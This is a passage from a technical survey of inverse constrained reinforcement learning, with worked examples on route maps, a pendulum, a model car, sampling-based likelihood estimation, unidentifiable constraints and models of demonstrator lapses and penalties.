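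Chance constraints may make errors like the sixth selection more likely, because a cell that agents enter by accident can still be forbidden. A cell at the edge of the usual routes, which agents slip into but have little reason to aim for, therefore remains a candidate.

The paper reports an experiment on one grid and no comparison with the trajectory-level method, so it is unclear how much of the algorithm's success is due to causal entropy.

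### Greedy selection without fixed masses

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry rely on Scobee and Sastry's bound for choosing constraints greedily, one at a time. It guarantees that two rounds eliminate at least 75% of the mass that the best pair of constraints would. The proof assumes that each trajectory has a fixed mass, which a constraint either removes or leaves unchanged. F doesn't satisfy this assumption because it averages logarithms over the possible outcomes.

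The traffic signal example violates the 75% guarantee. If a set of bans eliminates a mass M at the junction, F at the start is √(1 − M). The greedy choice is still X followed by Y, which together eliminate 0.7 at the junction, while the best pair, Y and W, eliminates 0.9. The value of 1 − F is therefore 0.45 for the greedy pair and 0.68 for the best pair, a ratio of 0.66. No smaller guarantee would hold in general either, because the ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero if the driver seldom reaches the junction and route 5 is sufficiently unattractive.

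This happens because averaging logarithms makes later gains larger. At the junction, eliminating the first 0.45 of the mass lowers F at the start by 0.26, and eliminating another 0.45 lowers it by a further 0.43. Greedy selection is reliable when gains shrink as the set grows, but here they can increase.

An observer could keep the guarantee by using probability mass again, with a constraint's mass defined as the probability that an agent following the original causal-entropy policy takes at least one action the constraint forbids. Apart from the complication of emptied states, this is again a coverage problem, and the greedy pair scores 0.35, while the best pair scores 0.45. But when outcomes are random, the constraint with the largest mass may not be the one that makes the demonstrations most probable.

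### Learned costs and increasing randomness

*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) uses causal entropy without a list of candidate constraints. The method assigns a penalty to each feature. It alternates between finding the policy that maximises reward plus causal entropy, minus the penalties, and raising the penalty for features that this policy encounters more often than the demonstrators do.

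They prove that the procedure converges in the tabular setting, where the states and actions are few enough to list, provided the policy adapts faster than the costs. The proof covers only the optimisation. The resulting costs may not match the rules the demonstrators followed, because several sets of costs can lead to the same feature totals.

Their grid experiment varied the amount of randomness, which the test by McPherson, Stocking and Sastry did not. With a set probability, the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell regardless of its chosen action. As this probability rose, the policies learned with causal entropy earned slightly less reward and broke slightly more constraints. Two methods based on the trajectory-level model performed similarly when there was little randomness but failed when there was more. This is what one would expect from Scobee and Sastry's condition that random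 outcomes should have little effect.

The three methods differ in other ways too. Baert and colleagues also compared them on simulated robots with deterministic dynamics, where causal entropy and the trajectory-level model are equivalent. Their method still earned higher rewards with fewer violations on three of the robots, so something other than causal entropy must explain part of its advantage. A more informative test would run the same algorithm twice on the grid, changing only how the recursion combines the values of the possible outcomes.

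## Continuous systems: discretising and sampling

The calculations so far need a table with an entry for every state, but in many physical systems the state varies continuously, so the states can't all be listed. A pendulum's state, for example, consists of its angle and angular velocity. An observer can divide each quantity into intervals, but every added quantity multiplies the number of cells. With ten intervals per quantity, a pendulum has 100 cells, and a car described by its two-dimensional position, heading and speed has 10,000. HalfCheetah, a simulated robot used as a test in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, has 18 state dimensions and would need 10^18 cells.

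Moving between cells is also less simple than in a grid world, where an agent can step into any neighbouring cell. A pendulum that is swinging quickly backwards can't move into the cell ahead of it, whatever torque its motor applies. Stocking and colleagues therefore work out the transitions from the pendulum's equation of motion,

θ̈ = (g/l) sin θ + u,

where θ is the angle, u is the torque, and gravity g and length l are both set to 1. The pendulum is upright at θ = 0 and hangs straight down at θ = π.

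### Building a table from the equations of motion

1. Choose bounds for each quantity. For the pendulum, the angle runs from 0 to 2π, the velocity from −6 to 6 radians per second and the torque from −2 to 2.
2. Divide the state space into equal cells and the torque range into a few fixed values. In the coarsest version, each of 100 cells is π/5 radians wide and covers 1.2 radians per second.
3. For each cell and torque, start the pendulum at the centre of the cell and simulate its motion for a fixed time Δt. The cell where it ends up is the next state.
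4. Record every candidate region that the pendulum crosses on the way.
5. Set the reward for the move to the reward rate at the cell's centre, multiplied by Δt.

Step 4 prevents the agent from jumping over a constraint. At 5.4 radians per second, the pendulum turns about 1.08 radians in 0.2 seconds. It therefore lands two cells further round, and the table of states alone would not include the cell it passed through.

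The observer can then calculate eliminated masses as before. The observer only has to check which candidate regions a demonstration's recorded curve passes through, without translating the demonstration into moves in the table.

The main weakness of this approximation is that every simulated move starts from the centre of a cell. The same torque applied elsewhere in the cell might take the pendulum through different regions, so a trajectory that the table allows may be impossible or unsafe for the real pendulum. Stocking and colleagues accept this because they need only the general pattern of behaviour.

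### How fine the grid must be

Stocking and colleagues divided the pendulum's state space into 100 candidate regions of equal size, so that none had an advantage from being larger. They tested two true constraints, C₁ near the bottom of the swing and C₂ about 54 degrees short of upright, each of which applied only at velocities between 0 and 1.2 radians per second. The demonstrator had to reach a goal state after five seconds with as little squared torque as possible. Of 100 random pairs of start and goal, 65 were usable, and the others required a movement that the pendulum could not complete in time.

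The demonstrations came from a trajectory optimiser that used the true equations of motion. This is a harder test than the grid worlds, where the simulated agents behaved exactly as the observer's model assumed. It is still favourable to the method, because the true constraint was always one of the candidates.

With a suitable time step, the true constraint ranked among the five most likely candidates after nine demonstrations for all tables of 100 to 1,600 cells. This narrows the search considerably but does not identify the constraint. The number of torque values made little difference.

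Finer grids described the motion more accurately. When Stocking and colleagues applied the torques chosen in the table to the true pendulum, it finished closer to its goal as the number of cells rose, with little benefit above 900. Predictions of which regions a demonstrator would enter stopped improving sooner, at about 400 cells. Constraint inference can tolerate errors in the path as long as the path goes through the right regions.

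Their measure may also hide small improvements. It compares the predicted probability of entering each region with the outcome of a single demonstration, which is always 0 or 1. If demonstrators enter a region 30% of the time, even a correct prediction of 0.3 will be off by 0.42 on average.

Shorter time steps can make the results less accurate here, although they improve accuracy in an ordinary simulation. This is because the table rounds the pendulum's state to the centre of a cell after every step. Over five seconds, this rounding happens 25 times with a step of 0.2 seconds but only 10 times with a step of 0.5 seconds.

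On the 100-cell grid, a time step of 0.2 seconds worked badly because the pendulum often could not reach a new cell. Full torque and gravity together accelerate it by at most 3 radians per second squared, so its velocity changes by at most 0.6 radians per second in one step, which is just the distance from the centre of a cell to its edge. Since the next step starts from the centre again, the modelled pendulum hardly ever gains speed, however long the motor pushes. With 400 or more cells, the results were stable across time steps.

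### A model of standing up

Stocking and colleagues hope to use the method to study low back pain, which can come from the lower spine, the hip or the pelvis. How a patient gets up from a chair may show which postures they avoid, and so which joint is stiff or painful. A simple model of this movement is an upright pendulum that can change length. Its state has four dimensions: angle, length and the rate of change of each.

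This is the 2,500-state problem that took about five minutes to run. The table has ten intervals each for angle and length but only five for each velocity, which avoids the 10,000 cells needed with ten for every variable. Each candidate constraint bans a combination of angle and length, whatever the velocities.

No single candidate could match the true constraint exactly, because the constraint did not line up with the candidate grid. After five simulated demonstrations, the two likeliest candidates closely matched it. This is encouraging, but it is one example with no patients, and the equations leave out an interaction between turning and changing length. Pain may also act more like a penalty than a ban, since a patient may sometimes put up with it.

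### Replacing the table with samples

Eliminated mass is a share of the unconstrained agent's trajectories, so an observer who can generate such trajectories can estimate it by counting. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2022) do this in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces*, which avoids the need for a table of states.

1. Use deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network policy π_θ that maximises

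 E[ R(ξ) − (1/β) log π_θ(ξ) ].

The second term rewards the policy for being unpredictable. Maximising the whole expression minimises the KL divergence from π_θ to the maximum-entropy distribution. The method then runs the policy many times from the demonstrator's starting state and calculates the fraction of runs that violate each candidate constraint. It treats these fractions as the eliminated masses and chooses a constraint as before.

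By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that n independent samples give an estimate more than ε away from the policy's true violation probability is at most

2 exp(−2ε²n).

With 10,000 samples, the chance of an error above 0.02 is less than 0.07% for any one candidate. This bound does not depend on the number of state dimensions, whereas the number of cells in a table grows exponentially with it.

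The inequality covers only sampling error, not the error that arises if the network has learned the wrong policy. Suppose a policy for the five-route map never takes route 1 but takes the others in the right proportions. The remaining routes have weights of 5, 4, 4 and 2. The estimated eliminated mass is then 9/15, or 0.6, for a ban on W and 5/15, or 0.33, for a ban on X. The correct values are 0.45 and 0.5, so the observer would wrongly rank W above X. Drawing more samples would not correct the ranking, because the estimates would converge to 0.6 and 0.33.

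To reduce this danger, Stocking and colleagues have the network select from a fixed set of actions. Most deep learning methods for continuous actions use a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak. A driver who might pass an obstacle on either side needs a distribution with two peaks, and a Gaussian policy tends to settle on one strategy. Their method keeps the states continuous but still approximates the actions.

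### Sampling for a near-perfect demonstrator

Counting becomes unreliable when β is high, because nearly all the samples follow the best path. If β on the five-route map were ten times its original value, route 5 would have a probability of about 0.00005, so 10,000 samples would probably not include it. The observer would then estimate that bans on Y and W eliminate all the probability, as if they left the driver no route.

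The remedy is to sample at a lower β and correct the result, a technique called importance sampling. Let β_s be the value used for sampling and β_d the demonstrator's value. For a constraint C,

Z_d(C) / Z_s = [Z_s(C) / Z_s] × E[ exp((β_d − β_s)R(ξ)) ],

where Z_s is the partition function at β_s with no added constraint. The first factor is the share of samples that obey C. The second is an average over those samples, with more weight on the ones that earn a higher reward. Since Z_s is the same for every candidate, the smallest product belongs to the likeliest constraint.

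For example, an observer can sample routes at the original β and correct for a driver whose β is twice as high. The observer then weights each route in the average by its original exponentiated reward, which is 5, 5, 4, 4 or 2.

| Ban | Share of samples that obey it | Average weight | Product | Eliminated mass at the higher β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
| X | 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.58 |
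| Y | 0.55 | 4.09 | 2.25 | 0.48 |
| W | 0.55 | 4.09 | 2.25 | 0.48 |

The last column is 1 minus the product divided by 4.3. A direct calculation at the higher β would give the same values.

The correction works less well when the two values of β are far apart. Each extra unit of reward multiplies a sample's weight by e^(β_d − β_s), so the few samples with the highest reward can determine the whole average. The rest of the observer's 10,000 samples then add little information.

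### The pendulum without a grid of states

Stocking and colleagues repeated the pendulum test with the same two true constraints, 100 candidate regions and 65 demonstrations for each constraint. The simulation used steps of 1/60 of a second and five torque values. They trained a separate policy for each of the 65 goals, then ran each policy 10,000 times from the demonstrator's starting state.

For both constraints, the true region was among the most likely candidates after only a few demonstrations. Sampling was about as accurate as the best version of the table on C₁, near the bottom of the swing, and more accurate on C₂. The paper attributes this difference to the unstable motion around C₂, which the table approximates poorly. Close to upright, a small error in the angle grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second, so rounding to the centre of a cell causes larger errors than it does near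 the bottom.

Stocking and colleagues ranked candidate constraints by their average violation rate across demonstrations, which may have reduced accuracy. Each demonstration has its own start and goal, so a candidate's eliminated mass M differs between demonstrations, and adding the candidate multiplies the likelihood by the product of the separate factors 1/(1 − M).

The two rules can disagree. Suppose region A has eliminated masses of 0.9 and 0 in two demonstrations, and region B has 0.5 in both. B has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.45, but banning A makes the two demonstrations ten times as probable, while banning B makes them four times as probable.

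The Bayesian confidence formula needs the same adjustment, with (1 − M)^N replaced by the product of (1 − M) over the demonstrations. If each ban were considered separately as the only possible constraint, with a prior probability of 1 in 100, the observer would be about 9% sure of a ban on A and about 4% sure of a ban on B.

### A person driving a model car

In the second test, a person drove a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car along a track. The driver tried to stay in the right-hand lane and reach the end quickly while avoiding an obstacle region marked on the road. A motion-capture system recorded the car's position, and Stocking and colleagues inferred its speed and heading from that data.

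They chose the reward and β so that the trained policy matched the person's driving when there was no obstacle to avoid. In Scobee and Sastry's terms, this is a baseline nominal MDP. They then sampled 1,000 trajectories and discarded those that left the track or never reached the goal. The candidate set had 28 regions, 14 in each lane.

The person drove past the obstacle seven times, and the method inferred a constraint from each drive separately. Three drives gave the candidate that best matched the obstacle. The other four gave the region next to it, because the driver had turned slightly earlier than necessary. An early turn bypasses a stretch of open road as well as the obstacle, so one drive can't show which of them the driver had to avoid.

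Pooling the seven drives would probably have identified the best-matching region. They all shared one precomputed ranking, so if no drive entered that region, the neighbouring region must have ranked above it. The three drives that gave the best match must then have entered the neighbouring region, which would rule it out for the pooled set.

With only one drive, the confidence formula would not have revealed this ambiguity, because it compares the top-ranked constraint only with having no constraint. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* instead infers a probability distribution over constraints, which can split probability between neighbouring regions. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues also argue, in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, that practitioners want a measure of confidence in an inferred constraint before deciding whether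 to use it.

### What the observer can prepare in advance

As with the table, an observer who knows the start and goal can rank every candidate before the first demonstration. Here, that advance work includes training the policy. Stocking and colleagues say that checking a demonstration against the ranking is very quick, but they don't report times in seconds for the check or the training.

An unexpected goal can remove this advantage. The car needed only one policy because its goal was always the same, but the pendulum needed 65. Stocking and colleagues also did not prepare the pendulum test entirely in advance, since they chose β to fit the demonstrations.

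Their experiments infer only one constraint at a time, but the same samples could be used for greedy selection. After choosing a constraint, the observer would discard the samples that violate it and repeat the count on the rest. Each round would leave fewer samples, making the estimates less reliable. On the five-route map, about 5,000 of 10,000 samples would remain after banning X, about 3,000 after also banning Y, and about 1,000 after also banning W.

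Sampling removes the need to list the states, but the observer still has to list the candidate constraints. A grid of candidates over every dimension would grow as fast as a grid of states. When there are many dimensions, the neural network from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* can replace the list. Agents trained with it matched expert performance on a simulated robot with 113 state dimensions. But the observer needs the demonstrations throughout training, and the learned function is harder to interpret than a named region.

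## Constraints that faultless demonstrations cannot reveal

An observer may miss some of the agent's constraints even with the correct reward, dynamics and rationality parameter β, and demonstrations that never violate them. More demonstrations of the same task would eventually reveal some of the missed constraints, but not all.

In a deterministic MDP, constraints affect the maximum-entropy model only by making trajectories infeasible. Two constraint sets that leave the same trajectories feasible therefore assign the same probability to any given record of demonstrations, and no amount of data on that task can distinguish them. If they leave different trajectories feasible, a long enough record will distinguish them, because the model gives every feasible trajectory a nonzero probability.

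### Moves the agent would hardly ever make

In the grid world, Scobee and Sastry's method missed the ban on moves up and to the left because the agent had almost no use for them. A long enough record would in principle have provided evidence of the ban, but it might have had to be very long.

Suppose the five-route map has a sixth route, a long loop that passes through a place V and has an exponentiated reward of 0.02. If V is open and there are no other bans, the driver takes this route about once in 1,000 trips. After about 4,600 trips without a visit to V, the record would be 100 times as probable with a ban on V as without one. If β were twice as high, reaching that ratio would take about 990,000 trips. If the driver chose routes at random, it would take 26 trips.

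A skilled demonstrator provides little evidence about constraints that never affect its behavior, although its skill strengthens the evidence for a ban on X.

### Constraints behind other constraints

People who obey a building's closure never reach its rooms, so they move the same way whether or not one of the rooms is also off limits. Once the observer has inferred the closure, adding a ban on the room rules out no further trajectories, so its eliminated mass is zero.

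This kind of shielding can also prevent the observer's mistakes from being corrected. On the five-route map, real bans on Y and W keep the driver away from X, so if the observer wrongly infers a ban on X, no further trip between the same two points could refute it.

Shielding can also be partial, as it was for the unmarked cells of the obstacle that the volunteers walked round.

### Different bans with the same effect

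If a one-way approach road is the only way onto a bridge, a ban on the road and a ban on the bridge have equal likelihood, as in the earlier example. The greedy procedure has to pick one arbitrarily. The other ban then has an eliminated mass of zero, so the procedure never adds it to the list.

The tie holds only for journeys that start and finish outside the stretch between the approach road and the bridge. A driver who sets off from a house on that stretch has to cross the bridge, so one such trip shows that the bridge is open.

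### How much of an unsafe region is provable

In 2018, Chou and colleagues asked which states an observer could prove unsafe using only safe demonstrations. As before, the observer knows everything about the task except the constraint, and assumes nothing about the shape of the unsafe region. The demonstrations must be optimal, or exceed the optimal cost by no more than a known factor.

Their theorem covers systems that move a distance of at most Δx in each time step. It shows that every provably unsafe state lies within Δx of the region's boundary:

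1. A lower-cost trajectory shows only that at least one of its states is unsafe.
2. To prove that a particular state is unsafe, the observer needs a lower-cost trajectory on which every other state is known to be safe. Combining several trajectories doesn't remove this requirement. If each of them contains some other doubtful state, the observer can suppose that those other states are unsafe and this one is safe.
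3. The states just before and after the unsafe one are therefore safe. The system moves at most Δx between them and the unsafe state, so the boundary can be no further away than that.

For a square obstacle 10 metres across and an agent that moves at most half a metre per step, the provable part is at most 19% of the obstacle's area. Halving the time step reduces this to about 10%. In continuous time, only the boundary is provable.

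Even within this shell, the observer may be unable to prove much. If cost is path length, no shorter path enters an obstacle at just one state along a long straight edge, so the observer cannot prove that the region behind the edge is constrained. Restrictive dynamics have a similar effect, because a system with only one way from one waypoint to the next has no lower-cost alternative to compare. In the 5-by-5 grid described earlier, both doubtful cells lay inside the shell, but no task could separate them.

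The observer can prove more by making stronger assumptions. In another test, Chou and colleagues simulated a robot that would slip on slopes above a certain steepness. They defined the constraint by slope instead of position and recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration. A limit on slope applies everywhere, so a path across one hillside provides evidence about others.

*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) uses assumptions about shape in the same way. For example, suppose an observer knows that the unsafe region is a single rectangle aligned with the grid, and has proved that two cells are unsafe. If these are opposite corners of a block of four cells by five, all 20 cells in the block must be unsafe. If there might be two rectangles, only the original two cells are certain to be unsafe.

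When the number of simple shapes is unknown, the observer can find the smallest number that fits the data. But the true number may be larger, because some parts of the constraint may never have affected a demonstration. Chou and colleagues can keep their guarantees by allowing for more shapes than could be needed, but the regions they can then prove safe or unsafe may be small.

### What a likelihood ranking adds

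The maximum-likelihood method can rank constraint sets that the exclusion argument leaves tied. In the 5-by-5 grid, no shorter path entered just one of the doubtful cells, but a longer path could enter one and turn back. A maximum-entropy agent sometimes takes longer paths, so each demonstration that avoids a cell adds a little evidence that the cell is forbidden. Banning both cells eliminates the most probability mass and ranks first, unless the observer penalises larger sets. As β increases, longer paths become less likely and this evidence weakens.

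A ranking can also favour bans deep inside an obstacle, beyond the outer cells whose bans can be proved. If the direct route to the goal passes through the middle of the obstacle, banning a central cell eliminates a large probability mass of trajectories and may be the observer's first choice. The ban is then a good explanation of the detours, but they don't prove that the cell is forbidden. As long as every journey starts and ends outside the obstacle, a solid block has the same likelihood as a closed ring of forbidden cells around permitted ones.

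### Missing from the list does not mean permitted

A planner that uses the inferred list will normally treat anything not on it as permitted, which the demonstrations don't justify. If an observer starts with a 1% probability that V is off limits, 100 trips that avoid V raise it to about 1.1%, so the trips provide almost no evidence about V, and what little they provide favours a ban.

A missing constraint does little harm while the task stays the same, because the agent has no reason to violate it, but a new start or goal can give it a reason to. On an open grid, the shortest path from the bottom-right corner to the top-left is eight diagonal moves up and to the left. Scobee and Sastry's method failed to ban this move, so a policy planned with their inferred constraints would favour it.

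Before using a plan, an observer can check for this danger by calculating (1 − M)^N for each unvisited state on the route. This is the chance that an unrestricted agent would have missed the state in all N demonstrations. For V it is 0.90 after 100 demonstrations, so V's absence from them is only weak evidence that V is forbidden.

Chou and colleagues' 2019 method uses a stricter test. It assumes that a state is safe and looks for a constraint consistent with the data, then assumes that the state is unsafe and looks again. If it finds such a constraint under only one assumption, the state's status is certain. If it finds one under both, it marks the state as "unsure". A cautious planner can use only the states that are certainly safe, but it may then be unable to reach a new goal.

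### Choosing the next start and goal

An observer who can request demonstrations may be able to resolve the doubtful cases. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) choose each new start and goal so that the path between them is likely to touch an uncertain part of the constraint's boundary.

1. Find the points where existing demonstrations touch the unknown constraint. At these points, the demonstrator could have made the path cheaper with a small change, and no known constraint prevents that change. The direction of the change also indicates which way the boundary faces.
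2. Fit a Gaussian process to these points. This is a statistical model of an unknown function that gives both an estimate and an uncertainty at every location. Draw several possible boundaries from it.
3. On each possible boundary, find the most uncertain point.
4. Choose a start and goal on either side of that point, so that the cheapest path between them should press against the boundary there. Since the boundary may curve either way, choose one pair for each case.
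5. Add the new demonstrations to the data and repeat.

Qiu and colleagues compared this method with choosing starts and goals at random. They measured accuracy as the share of sampled locations that each method correctly classified as safe or unsafe. They used 2,500 locations for a simulated unicycle and 27,000 for a quadcopter with a 12-dimensional state.

| Test | Chosen starts and goals | Random starts and goals |
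|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter | 99.19% | 94.23% |

The differences are larger than they look, because many sampled locations are far from any boundary and easy to classify. On the third unicycle obstacle, choosing the starts and goals reduced the error rate from about 5% to 0.4%. The gain was much smaller for a simple point mass avoiding a rectangle, where accuracy rose from 96.92% to 97.62%. This may be because a smooth model fits sharp corners poorly. The method also did better on a real robot arm, but Qiu and colleagues give no accuracy figures for that test because its seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

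Like the maximum-likelihood method, this method requires a known cost function, known dynamics and demonstrations without violations. Instead of using a list of candidate constraints, it assumes that the constraint boundary is fairly smooth. It also assumes that each demonstration is locally optimal, whereas the maximum-entropy model allows for random lapses. If a driver weaves for no reason, each bend in the path could therefore be mistaken for contact with a constraint.

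Requesting a demonstration can be risky because the observer doesn't yet know which starts and goals are safe. Qiu and colleagues required an estimated probability of safety of only 0.55 for most endpoints and 0.3 for the others. Such low thresholds matter little in a simulation, but a person or a physical robot would need much higher ones.

An observer using the maximum-likelihood method could also request demonstrations, using the eliminated masses for each possible start and goal to decide which to request. The observer could test for the ban on moves up and to the left by requesting a trip from the bottom-right corner to the top-left. An unrestricted agent would very likely make that move, so even one trip without it would be strong evidence of a ban.

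### Better-paying behaviour that nobody demonstrated

Zhang and colleagues work with a fixed set of safe demonstrations. To make their synthetic violations, they take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and randomly alter the actions to make 64 variants. A dynamics model predicts where each variant would lead. The method adds up the predicted reward, including an estimate of later reward, and keeps the variants whose totals are higher than that of the demonstrator's own actions.

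This applies the exclusion argument to short stretches of behaviour. Proving that a variant breaks a constraint requires exact dynamics and an exact estimate of later reward, and learned models provide neither. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the variants against the true constraints of five simulated robots. Between 92% and 100% of the variants they had kept contained at least one violation.

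A neural network trained only on these variants had the same forbid-everything problem, rejecting every transition in a separate test set for all five robots. To place the boundary better, Zhang and colleagues add a second training signal based on the conditions that an optimal demonstration should satisfy. It penalises the network for rating demonstrated steps as forbidden or for placing them too far inside the permitted region. This signal alone made the network too permissive for four of the five robots. With both signals, the share of test transitions that the network permitted differed from the true share by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.53 for the variants alone and 0.23 for the second signal alone.

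Zhang and colleagues mainly compared their method with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from data that may contain violations. They scored both in four simulated mazes by dividing the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions by the total area the two regions covered. Their method averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. Each method had to mark 15% of the map as forbidden, so the score measured how well it located the forbidden region but not how well it estimated the region's size. When a planner used the maps to reach the goal from 20 starting points, it spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas with the new method's maps and 14% to 21% with ICSDICE's. Even with a perfect map, it spent up to 6% of its time there because its path sometimes cut corners.

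On the five robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. It learned the constraints without unsafe data, but both methods trained the robots' final policies from a further 200,000 transitions, of which 23% to 74% violated the true constraint, depending on the robot. Before this training, each method filtered out the transitions that its learned constraint marked as forbidden.

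Like the maximum-likelihood method, this method needs a known reward and demonstrations without violations, but it doesn't need known dynamics or a list of candidate constraints. Its proof requires a perfectly optimal demonstrator, a stronger assumption than the approximate rationality of the maximum-entropy model.

The network can also learn false constraints, because training raises its average rating over a whole variant, including any permitted steps. For one robot, about a quarter of the states in the selected variants were permitted.

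This approach works best when obeying the constraint reduces the demonstrator's reward. For two of the robots, the constraint was a speed limit and the reward increased with speed, so variants that earned more tended to break the limit. In the grid world, moves up and to the left took the agent away from its goal. Variants containing them would rarely earn more, so the method would have almost no examples from which to learn that those moves were banned.

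## Demonstrations that break the constraint

Zhang and colleagues' method, like Scobee and Sastry's, needs demonstrations without violations, but people who give demonstrations sometimes break rules. A driver may miss a sign, take a closed road because they are late, or decide that a restriction doesn't matter today. Chance constraints allow for slips caused by the environment, such as a skid, but not for forbidden actions that the agent chose.

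Under the maximum-likelihood method, a single violation gives the true constraint a likelihood of zero, even if a million other demonstrations respect it.

Suppose the bans on Y and W are really in force on the five-route map. The driver takes route 5 on 99 trips and once slips onto route 1, which passes through X and Y. That one trip rules out bans on X and Y, so the observer can choose only W. Banning W leaves routes 1, 3 and 5, with a combined weight of 11, and raises the log-likelihood of the record by

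100 × ln(20/11) = 59.8 nats.

The procedure accepts this ban and then has no candidates left. The resulting model predicts route 1 on 45% of trips and route 3 on 36%, although the driver took route 1 only once and never took route 3. The KL divergence between the record and the model is still 1.64, which suggests that the model is missing something. But the stopping rule depends only on the improvement from each new ban, so it would not alert the observer to the poor fit.

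### Allowing for lapses

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published method. Suppose that on each trip the driver ignores all the rules with probability ε = 0.01 and then follows the nominal model. On the other trips, the driver obeys C. The probability of a trajectory becomes

P(ξ) = (1 − ε) P_C(ξ) + ε P₀(ξ),

where P_C is the model with the bans and P₀ is the nominal model.

1. With no bans, route 5 has a probability of 0.1 and route 1 has 0.25. The log-likelihood of the record is 99 ln 0.1 + ln 0.25 = −229.3.
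2. With bans on Y and W, an obedient driver always takes route 5. Its probability is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.991.
3. Only a driver who is ignoring the rules takes route 1, so its probability is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025.
4. The log-likelihood with both bans is 99 ln 0.991 + ln 0.0025 = −6.9, a gain of about 222 nats over no ban.

| Bans | Gain if violations are impossible | Gain if 1% of trips ignore the rules |
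|---|---|---|
| X | ruled out | 63.5 |
| Y | ruled out | 54.1 |
| W | 59.8 | 59.3 |
| Y and W | ruled out | 222.5 |
| X, Y and W | ruled out | 222.5 |

The slip now lowers the score of the correct pair of bans by only 4.6 nats, while each of the other 99 trips raises it by 2.3. But X still has the highest score of any single ban, so a greedy observer would add it first and end up with all three bans.

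If drivers behave this way, more data makes the original method worse. A driver who ignores the rules on 1% of trips passes through Y on 0.45% of them. The chance that no trip has ruled out the ban on Y is 64% after 100 trips and about 1% after 1,000.

### The price of simple repairs

An observer could discard the bad runs and apply the original method to the rest. This requires labels for the bad runs, and Scobee and Sastry recognised that such labels may not exist. Discarding a run because it enters a place that other runs avoid is circular, since the observer doesn't yet know whether that place is off limits.

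Another option is to accept a ban if no more than a fixed share of demonstrations violate it. This requires choosing an error rate, and a high one admits false constraints. If a driver is under no constraint, the chance that none of ten trips visits X is 1 in 1,024. The chance that at most one does is 11 in 1,024, so tolerating one violation in ten makes accepting a false ban on X 11 times as likely.

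The lapse model also requires an error rate ε, but its value hardly matters in this example. The gain from banning Y and W is 221 nats at ε = 0.001 and 216 at ε = 0.1. The rate matters more for a constraint that eliminates little probability. If a ban eliminates a probability mass of 0.1, offsetting one violation takes 25 obedient demonstrations at ε = 0.1, 45 at ε = 0.01 and 66 at ε = 0.001.

The model also assumes that lapses are independent and that a driver who ignores one rule ignores them all. A driver who regularly cuts through Y but never enters W would not fit the model.

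### A finite penalty

In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown propose Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning (BICRL). It infers a probability distribution over sets of forbidden states, together with a penalty λ for entering one. As Liu and colleagues describe it in their survey, the likelihood comes from the causal-entropy policy, with one factor for each recorded action:

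P(ξ | C, λ) ∝ ∏ₜ exp(Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ)).

Q and V are the soft values of actions and states from the Bellman recursion, but Q now includes the penalty. For a finite penalty, it has the form

Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ 1[a leads to a forbidden state] + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′).

The survey instead gives the penalty term as λ times the logarithm of an indicator that is zero at a violation. A violation still makes this term minus infinity for any positive λ, so the formula, taken literally, would allow no violations.

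BICRL can learn from partial trajectories, and even from unconnected state-action pairs, because each recorded action has its own factor in the likelihood. For example, it could use data from a camera that covers only one junction.

The grid world's 81 cells alone allow about 2 × 10^24 possible sets of forbidden states, too many to score one by one. BICRL therefore uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples candidate sets by moving between them in small steps and visits those that explain the demonstrations better more often. The observer can report the most probable set or average the samples to estimate the probability that each state is forbidden.

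The five-route map shows why a distribution can be more useful than a single answer. If bans are absolute and all eight combinations of bans on X, Y and W start out equally probable, the earlier record of ten faultless trips by route 5 raises the probabilities of bans on Y and W to almost 100% and leaves the probability of a ban on X at about 50%. The distribution is a fair summary because once Y and W are banned, the trips give no evidence about X. The greedy procedure would report a ban on X as though it were as well supported as the others.

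The 100 trips with one slip can also be modeled by reducing a route's reward by λ for each banned place on it. With bans on Y and W, each of the first four routes breaks one rule, so the penalty multiplies their weights by e^(−λ). The likelihood is highest when the model predicts violations on 1% of trips, which happens at λ = ln 891, or about 6.8. The gain over no ban is again about 222 nats. A lapse model with an error rate of 1 in 90 would assign each route exactly the same probability as this model does.

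Unlike the lapse model, the penalty model provides evidence about whether X is also banned. If it were, route 1 would break two rules and routes 3 and 4 only one, so a driver willing to break one rule would probably have used route 3 or 4. With λ fixed at 6.8 and equal prior probabilities, the probability of a ban on X falls to about 0.2%. Violations can thus provide information that faultless demonstrations do not, although the conclusion here rests on a single trip.

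*Bayesian Methods* reports more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier approaches. The sampling takes a lot of computation because the Bellman recursion has to run again for each proposed change. The paper's hierarchical version reduces this computation by inferring constraints in separate parts of the environment and then combining them.

Liu and colleagues add that sampling constraint sets is intractable in continuous state spaces. A variational alternative trains a neural network to give each state-action pair a probability distribution over ratings from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted). In the maximum-entropy model, a rating φ multiplies a trajectory's weight, so it acts as a penalty of −ln φ. A rating of 0.01 therefore penalizes the pair by 4.6 but does not forbid it. Subramanian and colleagues' confidence-aware method uses a low percentile of the distribution as the rating,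 so that uncertainty makes the inferred constraint stricter.

### A separate penalty for each rule

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, learn a different penalty for each state, action and feature. A constraint with such a penalty is a soft constraint. They define the agent's reward as

R_C = R_N − R_R,

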